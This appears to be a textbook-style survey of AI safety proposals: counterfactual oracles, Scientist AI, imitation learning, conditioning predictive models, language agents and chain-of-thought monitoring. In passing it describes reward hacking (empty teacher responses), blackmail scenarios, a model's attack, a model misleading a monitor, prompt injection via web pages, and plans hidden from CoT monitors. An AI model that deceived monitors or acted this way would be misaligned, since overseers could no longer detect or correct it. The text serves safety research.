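Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed the counterfactual oracle to remove the motive for manipulation. As *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes it, a separate mechanism occasionally hides the oracle's answer from everyone. The oracle receives a score only on these occasions. If $E$ is the event that the answer stays hidden, and $q_0$ is the probability of the outcome when nobody reads an answer, the expected loss is

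$$P(E)\,\ell(p,q_0)$$

The forecast can't affect $q_0$, so the best answer is simply $q_0$.

This removes the oracle's motive to influence people, but its answers can still influence them. Suppose the charity's appeal has a 30% chance of success without a published forecast. The oracle answers 30%, which is correct only if nobody reads the forecast. When donors read it, the chance falls to 5%.

That is an advantage for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* points out that people who ask about future risks want forecasts that help them prevent the harm. An oracle rewarded for correctly predicting what happens after people read its answers would have a reason to avoid such forecasts.

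The method can't train an agent whose every output takes effect. Suppose the harness withholds some commands and scores the model only on those. If the score depends on whether the tests pass, every withheld command gets the same score, because none of them ran. Each $r_i$ in the earlier formula then equals $J$, so the gradient $p_i(r_i-J)$ is zero. Scoring the commands that ran would let the model learn, but it would also reward the model for changing the world again.

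*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a different version of the oracle, in which the answer is hidden only in the world model the system uses for planning, so users can see every real answer. This wouldn't help with tool calls either, because if the harness ignores all commands in the planning model, no command is better than another.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also proposed a low-bandwidth oracle, which limits how much information each answer can contain. This makes manipulation harder when a person reads the answer, but gives much less protection when software acts on the answer, since a single yes or no can authorise a payment.

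### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a design intended to restore both arguments. It would generate theories that explain data and use them to estimate the probabilities of answers to questions. Its only action would be to output these estimates, and it would have no persistent goals. Unlike an ordinary language model, it would model the world and not just what people write about it.

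Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, develop the design mathematically. Its central component is the Predictor, which approximates a Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from a prior and a fixed dataset. The Predictor has the following safeguards:

- **Separating claims from facts:** if a company states that its product is safe, the dataset records only that the company made the statement. Whether it is true is a separate question for the Predictor. Text by people with goals is then evidence to explain and not behaviour to imitate.
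- **Ignoring consequences in training:** developers may not reward the Predictor for the effects of its answers, or choose between versions according to those effects.
- **Treating answers as interventions:** the Predictor estimates what would happen if it gave an answer, using the $do$ notation from the two-file example. No training signal flows back from those effects.

The first safeguard addresses the weakness in the myopia argument, which is that a model can acquire goals by imitating people. The rule about consequences excludes the kind of selection that Krueger and colleagues studied. Treating answers as interventions would also keep people from wrongly inferring that a deletion is safe because an expert would have chosen it.

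The scaffold, the rest of the system, is ordinary software that determines how the Predictor's estimates are used. In the charity example, either 0.05 or 0.8 would be accurate once published. The scaffold must select one using explicit rules that people can audit, such as preferring the forecast with the lower predicted risk of harm. The designers choose which outcome to prefer, so that preference doesn't arise unnoticed in training.

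Before releasing an answer, the scaffold also uses the Predictor as a guardrail. If $H$ is a harmful event chosen by the designers and $c$ is the context, it calculates

$$\Delta=\max\bigl(0,\ \operatorname{logit} Q(H\mid c,do(\text{release}))-\operatorname{logit} Q(H\mid c,do(\text{withhold}))\bigr)$$

where $Q$ is the Predictor's estimate and $\operatorname{logit} p=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. The scaffold withholds the answer if $\Delta$ reaches a threshold.

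$\Delta$ measures the relative change in risk. With a threshold of 0.5, the guardrail would block an answer that raised the risk from one in a million to three in a million ($\Delta\approx1.10$). It would allow an answer that raised the risk from 30% to 40% ($\Delta\approx0.44$), although this adds far more expected harm. Designers could adjust the threshold to the existing level of risk, but the basic rule uses a fixed threshold.

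### Objections to Scientist AI

One worry is that training could produce a dangerous Predictor by chance, even without a reward for causing harm. Bengio and colleagues respond with a theorem. They group Predictors into bands with similar loss, and let $R$ be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training. If training multiplies the dangerous share in each band by at most $C$, then at every training step

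$$P(\text{dangerous Predictor})\le C\,R$$

The theorem is straightforward, and the important question is whether $C$ and $R$ are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that $R$ is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, harm occurs only if a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot misses danger in 100 conversation turns with each of 100 users. If 1% of Predictors make each error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all of them is $0.01^{10{,}000}=10^{-20{,}000}$. They argue that $C$ should be small because training doesn't directly reward harm.

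Errors in neural networks may be far from independent, though. A single mistaken belief could produce thousands of wrong judgements, as when Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly interpreted real systems as simulated. Bengio and colleagues' theorem doesn't assume independence, and they acknowledge that $R$ could be larger if harmful errors lie in directions that barely affect the loss. They haven't established that $R$ is small for any specific danger. Sampling alone couldn't prove that $R$ is small enough, although it could show that $R$ is too large.

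The Predictor might still learn to steer the world. To rule this out formally, Bengio and colleagues require training to be symmetrical, so that swapping equally likely futures doesn't change how it proceeds. They illustrate the same condition for a trained Predictor with an example in which its forecasts influence whether a number rises or falls by one. A Predictor that met the condition couldn't steer the number to 10 from both sides, because it treats 10 and −10 alike. It could still steer the number to 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. The protection therefore depends on which futures are symmetrical, and Bengio and colleagues say it is hard to test from outside.

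The rule against selecting by consequences may also be hard to follow over several generations of Predictors. The design allows developers to add the observed effects of one Predictor's answers to the next one's dataset, as ordinary facts to predict. But a company that kept developing only the versions whose answers brought in customers would be selecting for effects again. That would violate the mathematical rule, but only the company's own decisions could prevent it.

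The Predictor could also contain information about a danger that its outputs don't reveal. To limit this, the system proposes explanations in ordinary language, and the Predictor is trained on how well they account for the data. Bengio and colleagues accept that some of the Predictor's knowledge might never appear in such explanations, but they argue that a hidden aim would still have to cause coordinated errors to do serious harm. This reply therefore also depends on $R$ being small.

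Even a Predictor with no aims can make mistakes, and the safety theorem doesn't cover harm from missing data or too little computing power, or agents built around the Predictor. The 2026 work specifies how the system should separate claims from facts but doesn't provide a finished method. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes that approaches of this kind differ significantly from how developers train leading models, and that Scientist AI could serve as a guardrail for an agent built by other methods.

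*AI Safety* (2026) describes an arrangement in which an agent might propose installing a software patch and the Predictor would estimate the consequences. Because this estimate would help determine whether the patch runs, the argument that the Predictor has no means to act would no longer apply. The argument that it has no motive could still hold, provided developers never rewarded it for how the patches it approved turned out. A wrong estimate could still let a harmful patch through, so *AI Safety* recommends adding other controls that are partly independent of the Predictor.

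## Safety arguments from human imitation and readable plans

Three safety arguments can still hold when a language model is connected to a shell. The model might choose only the kinds of actions that people choose, its operators might be able to pick whose behaviour it predicts, and they might be able to read its plans before it carries them out. Whether these arguments hold depends on how developers trained the model.

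### Why a close imitator rarely does what people rarely do

*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) points out that no person has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people in that position would accept human extinction. A model that took control and let everyone die would therefore be a very poor imitation of a person. The better a model imitates people, the less likely it is to behave this way.

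The argument covers actions as well as words, because a model can learn how often people run a command just as it learns how often they write a sentence. If programmers delete the live database in one session out of a million, a perfect imitator does so at the same rate, whether or not a harness executes its commands. The argument also allows the imitator to have foresight, because people plan for effects and a good imitation of a person may do so too.

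This limits catastrophes more than ordinary harm. People commit fraud and accidentally delete files, and an imitator will do the same. A company that runs ten million sessions should expect about ten deleted databases at the rate above.

One objection to the safety argument from human imitation is that nobody has ever been able to take control of the world, so history doesn't show what a person with that ability would do. The best reply is that imitating people gives a model no obvious way to gain that ability. The argument is therefore weaker for an imitator that becomes far more capable than the people it learned from.

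Krueger's *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019) argues that a model that imitates human decisions competently can be expected to learn a planning process. "Achieve this goal in the best way" might be simpler to learn than "achieve it as a person would", so the model might learn the former and plan much more ruthlessly than any person. Cohen and Hutter reply that even very thorough human work, such as agonising over a paper's wording for hours, is easy to distinguish from taking over the world to be certain of success. They see no reason why a model that explains all its training data would confuse the two.

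They give a similar reply to the worry that an imitator might continue a story about an AI that conquers the world. The human author of such a story doesn't know how to conquer the world, so the character's actions would fail even if someone connected the imitator to the internet. This reassurance doesn't extend to smaller harms. The blackmail scenarios described earlier also resemble fiction, but an imitator could carry them out because sending a threatening email takes no superhuman skill.

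Other critics worry that part of the network could develop its own goal, cooperate during training and misbehave afterwards. Cohen and Hutter answer that such a part would have no evidence that its choices affect anything beyond the current prediction. That answer is less convincing for agents trained on their own attempts, because their training text includes the results of their commands. Cohen and Hutter don't extend their conclusion to such systems. They contrast imitators with long-term planning reinforcement learning agents, which they consider a serious danger.

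### How small differences add up

No real model imitates people perfectly. A standard measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D(H\,\|\,M)=\mathbb{E}_{H}\left[\ln\frac{P_H(x)}{P_M(x)}\right]$$

where $x$ is a sequence of actions and results, $P_H$ is its probability when a person acts, and $P_M$ is its probability when the model acts. The unit is the nat. The divergence of a long sequence is the sum of the average divergences at each step.

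To find out what this implies for a particular event, such as a deleted database, one can use total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that $P_H$ and $P_M$ give to any event. A result called Pinsker's inequality limits it to

$$\text{TV}\le\sqrt{D/2}$$

Suppose the divergence is 0.001 nats per step. After 10 steps the total is 0.01, and the bound is $\sqrt{0.005}\approx0.07$. So an event that almost never happens when a person acts has a probability of at most about 7% when the model acts. After 2,000 steps the total is 2 and the bound is 1, which excludes nothing because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1.

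The bound is only an upper limit, but large differences are possible at this divergence. Suppose a model matches people except for a 0.1% chance at each step of running a command no person would run. Its divergence per step is $-\ln 0.999\approx0.001$. The chance that it runs such a command at least once is $1-0.999^{10}\approx1\%$ in 10 steps, but $1-0.999^{2000}\approx86\%$ in 2,000. Some agents take well over a thousand actions in one run, as Claude Mythos 5 did.

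Matching people's commands is also not enough if the people knew something that the model doesn't, as in the earlier two-file example.

### An imitator that asks for help

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator that learns while it acts and asks a person when it is unsure. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of several plausible models of the person gives it. With the remaining probability, it lets the person choose.

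For example, suppose one plausible model of a programmer gives a 90% chance of listing a folder and a 10% chance of deleting it, while another gives 60% and 40%. The imitator then has a 60% chance of listing the folder, a 10% chance of deleting it, and a 30% chance of asking for help. If either model gave deletion no chance, the imitator would never delete the folder on its own.

The researchers tested this in a simulated travel agency, where an employee picks restaurants for three clients who leave if the choices stop suiting them. There were about half a million possible models of the employee. In roughly 12,000 recommendations, the imitator asked for help an average of about 487 times, and no client left in any of 20 runs.

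They also proved that requests for help become rarer over time, and that the total divergence after $t$ steps grows no faster than $t^{2/3}$. A fixed error at every step would make it grow in proportion to $t$. They proved separately that an event that is unlikely enough when the person acts stays unlikely when the imitator acts. The event can include what the environment does in response, so the theorem covers effects as well as commands.

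However, "unlikely enough" can be extreme. Let $p$ be the event's probability when the person acts. For large values of $1/p$, the bound on its probability under the imitator is roughly

$$\frac{t^2 s}{\bigl(\ln(t^2s/27p)\bigr)^3},\qquad s=\frac{|A|}{\alpha^{3}}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right)$$

where $|A|$ is the number of possible actions, $w$ is the weight that the imitator first gives to the correct model of the person, and $\alpha$ sets how plausible a model must be for the imitator to consider it. With two actions, 100 steps, $w=0.1$ and $\alpha=0.001$, the bound falls below 1 only when $p$ is smaller than about $10^{-74{,}000}$. The theorem shows that safety can carry over in principle, but the good results in the travel agency don't come from this bound.

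The theorems also assume that the correct model of the person is among those considered, and that an action has the same effect whoever chooses it. The two-file example breaks the second assumption, because only the expert's choice depends on which file is live. Ordinary language models have no comparable guarantee, because they don't compare a set of models of the person and ask for help when those models disagree. The imitation argument still gives good reason to expect a model trained only on human behaviour to act roughly as a person would in short tasks where the context contains what a person would know.

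### What training on results does to imitation

Training on results rewards a model for succeeding, whether or not it acts as a person would. This can turn a minority choice into the usual one, as in the earlier example with two commands. Developers often add a penalty based on the KL divergence between the trained model and the original, which seems to keep the model close to human behavior.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that this penalty keeps the model close to an imitator of people, which may not be close to people themselves. Suppose people never run a certain command, but the imitator gives it a 0.1% chance because its training data doesn't rule it out. A trained model that matches the imitator has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from people. Reinforcement learning can then make the command more common if it earns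 rewards.

Their main theorem concerns an idealised predictor that assigns probability to every computable explanation of its data, with more for simpler ones. Such a predictor must give some probability to people behaving normally until a new kind of event occurs and then doing whatever earns the most reward. A trained agent can therefore switch to nearly optimal reward-seeking after a simple unprecedented event while keeping its total divergence from the predictor modest, however safely the people behaved. More data reduces the problem very slowly, because simple new events keep occurring.

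The researchers looked for a similar weakness in a real language model, Mixtral. They had it write a student's side of a conversation and trained an agent, based on the same model, to write the teacher's side. They rewarded the agent more when the student's replies had a positive tone. They limited the agent's total divergence from Mixtral to 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

With a divergence budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to give empty responses. The student's replies were then empty too, and each was scored as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. Most of the divergence came from the first few responses. After those, the original model also gave further empty responses a high probability, so each one added little. Making the conversations longer lowered the average divergence per token but didn't make empty responses less frequent. When GPT-3.5 compared the agent and the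 original model as teachers, it chose the original model 89% of the time.

Even the 10-nat agents often gave empty responses. Ten nats corresponds to a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations would contain a teacher who did this. Mixtral had made empty responses more likely than they are in real conversations, and training exploited the difference.

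One proposal is to measure an agent's divergence from a cautious imitator that asks for help. This imitator assigns zero probability to any action that at least one plausible model of the person rules out, so the penalty for choosing that action is infinite. Nobody has a practical version for language models yet. Until someone does, a small divergence from a pretrained model is weak evidence that an agent trained on results still behaves like a person.

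### Choosing what the model predicts

*Conditioning Predictive Models*, by Hubinger and four co-authors, notes that a predictor can continue text by dangerous authors as well as safe ones. It therefore proposes conditioning the model on evidence that a person wrote the text, for example by asking it to predict the work of human safety researchers.

A prompt can give the model observations, but it can't stipulate facts about the world. "Conditioning Predictive Models" compares the collection of training data to a camera, which records some parts of the world and misses others. An operator can make the model predict what follows a web page that announces a discovery, but can't stipulate that the discovery is real. Given the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", GPT-3.5 wrote that no single solution existed. When the prompt presented the same title as a technical report from a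 research group, the model wrote an introduction that promised a full solution, but this didn't show that it was making its best attempt at one.

The model may also treat the text as fiction, or as a prompt someone wrote to get an answer. *Conditioning Predictive Models* considers these problems manageable and puts more weight on the risk that the model will predict another AI's output. In 1990, a record of an exceptionally strong chess game was evidence of exceptional human players, but by 2022 it was evidence of a computer. Similarly, asking for better work can make the model more likely to predict what an AI would write, including a malicious one.

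Suppose the model assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to a deceptive AI already existing and being able to fake whatever the prompt describes. If the probability that people would produce that result is only 1 in 10,000, the AI is about ten times as likely to be the author, and the model predicts the AI's text with a probability of about 91%. This is dangerous even if the model isn't superintelligent, just as a person doing their best to act like a malicious AI would be a bad adviser.

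*Conditioning Predictive Models* also discusses self-fulfilling predictions, which the previous section covered, and a risk involving simulations. If the model concludes that its data came from a simulation, it might predict what the simulation's operators would do next. Careful prompts can reduce some of these risks, for instance by describing a world where a disaster destroyed the chip factories and stopped AI progress. But the paper accepts that conditioning can't safely produce work beyond what some group of people could achieve.

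### Conditions that the operator doesn't choose

In an agent, the prompt is only the beginning of the condition. The model chooses its $k$-th action from

$$P_\theta(a_k\mid c,a_1,o_1,\ldots,a_{k-1},o_{k-1})$$

and the operator writes only $c$. The earlier actions $a$ come from the model and the observations $o$ come from its tools. After a few hundred calls, the operator's text may be a small part of the whole.

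Using a language model as an agent makes it hard to keep the model predicting a person. Tool-call markup and timestamps that show dozens of commands in a minute are strong evidence that an AI is acting, even if the prompt describes a human programmer. The agent's history also contains its own output. *Conditioning Predictive Models* warns that a model that recognises its own writing may start to predict itself, and then almost any continuation is correct, because the model itself produces the text it is predicting.

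The paper also advises against feeding the output of one run into the next. A year's worth of research is less plausible as human work if it appears overnight than if it appears after a year, so each round strengthens the evidence that an AI wrote it. A successful agent produces this kind of evidence as it works.

Other people may also write some of the observations that the model is conditioned on, such as the web pages an agent opens. A malicious author can include text meant to change the agent's behaviour, which may weaken the effect of the operator's careful prompt. Developers can filter or label text from outside sources, but the agent needs some of it to do its job.

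Training on rewards changes the prediction itself. If $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty and $r(x)$ is the reward for an output $x$, the best possible trained model is

$$P^*(x)\propto P_\theta(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

which has the form of an update on evidence. With $\beta=0.5$, an output that earns a reward of 1 gains a factor of $e^2\approx7.4$ over one that earns nothing. The authors of *Conditioning Predictive Models* hope that fine-tuning of this kind leaves a predictor with a new condition, but they say it is unclear when that happens. Even if it does, a reward for helpfulness fits both "this is a helpful AI" and "this is an AI pretending to be helpful". The silent teacher also shows that a model can stay fairly close to a predictor and still do things that people rarely do.

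Conditioning is therefore most useful with a pretrained model that writes a short text from a prompt the operator controls. It can still influence agents trained in other ways. Kutasov and colleagues reduced blackmail by training a model on stories about well-behaved AIs, although they aimed to make it act like a good AI rather than a person.

### Plans stored in ordinary language

People may be able to read what an agent intends to do even if it doesn't behave like a person. *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2023) makes this argument about programs that repeatedly call a language model and store their goals as readable text. Suppose an agent's notes contain the goal of tidying a folder, the belief that two test files are in the wrong place, and a plan to move them. A reader can predict its next command from what it seems to want and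 believe, much as people predict one another. The agent doesn't need genuine mental states for this, as long as it behaves as if it had them.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that language agents ease three problems in AI safety. The first is reward misspecification, where the score used in training differs from what the designers want. Designers of a language agent can state the goal in words instead of devising a score. The second is goal misgeneralisation, where a system learns a goal that matches the intended one only in situations like those in training. A language agent doesn't have to infer its goal from rewards if the goal is written down. The third is that people can't interpret most neural networks. A language agent stores its plan in a form they can read.

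The argument works best when developers write a program around a finished model. The program determines how the agent uses its notes, for example by adding the plan to the prompt before each command. Anyone reading the notes has to know how the program works, since it could in theory reverse every stored instruction, but developers know how their own software works.

A network still turns the plan into a command. A plan to move two files doesn't specify what to do if a file with the same name is already there. Models can also plan ahead without writing the plan down, as the rhyme experiments showed. A goal stated in words depends on the model's earlier training to interpret those words well, so a badly chosen reward in that training can still cause harm.

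If developers train the whole agent on results, the connection between plan and action becomes less certain. Training then adjusts the plan, like the agent's other text, to raise the score, and a score based only on passing tests doesn't measure whether the plan was accurate. For example, some of the written forecasts in *Internalizing the Future* looked plausible but predicted little.

The argument also covers only catastrophes in which humans lose control of an AI. Kirk-Giannini later stressed this limit in a reply to Yum, a critic who thought that aligned AI would be more useful to malicious people. If a user asks an agent to commit fraud, a readable plan helps only if someone other than the user reads it.

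### How far written reasoning explains actions

Current reasoning models write a chain of thought, a text in which they work through a problem before answering or calling a tool. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) calls monitoring this text a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety. Monitoring is most promising for hard tasks, because a network has a limited number of layers. When a problem takes more sequential steps than those layers can perform, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back.

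*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) reports that people can typically monitor current models on tasks that require written reasoning, but warns that this may not last. It uses another language model to rate the reasoning's legibility (how easily a reader can follow it) and coverage (how much of the necessary reasoning it includes). The ratings describe a model's default behaviour and don't account for a model that changes its reasoning strategically. They are also unsuitable as a training target, because a model could learn to score well without becoming easier to monitor.

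The 2026 experiments described earlier show that written reasoning can control actions without fully explaining them. Editing the reasoning of Anthropic's internal research model could stop its attack. But Esakkiraja and colleagues could often predict a tool call before any reasoning appeared, which suggests that the text sometimes follows a decision the model has already largely made. Claude Mythos 5's reasoning also misled a monitor. These individual cases don't establish how often reasoning explains actions.

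The training method affects how informative the reasoning is. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) finds that a badly specified reward can make reasoning harder to monitor, and lists other possible causes, including training a model against a monitor and accidentally letting the reasoning influence the grade. Grading only the final output may not prevent the problem, because the same network produces both the output and the reasoning. Future models may also do more of their reasoning in activations, where there is no text to read.

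A chain of thought that passes a monitor is weaker evidence of safety if the model writes down fewer of its harmful plans. Suppose 1% of runs involve a harmful plan, the model writes the plan down in 80% of those runs, and a monitor recognises 90% of the written plans and raises no false alarms. The monitor then catches 72% of the harmful runs, and a run that passes has about a 0.28% chance of being harmful. If training reduces the share of harmful plans that the model writes down to 20%, the monitor catches only 18% of the harmful runs, and the chance that a passing run is harmful rises to about 0.82%. The monitor would flag fewer runs in the second case, although the number of harmful runs had not changed.
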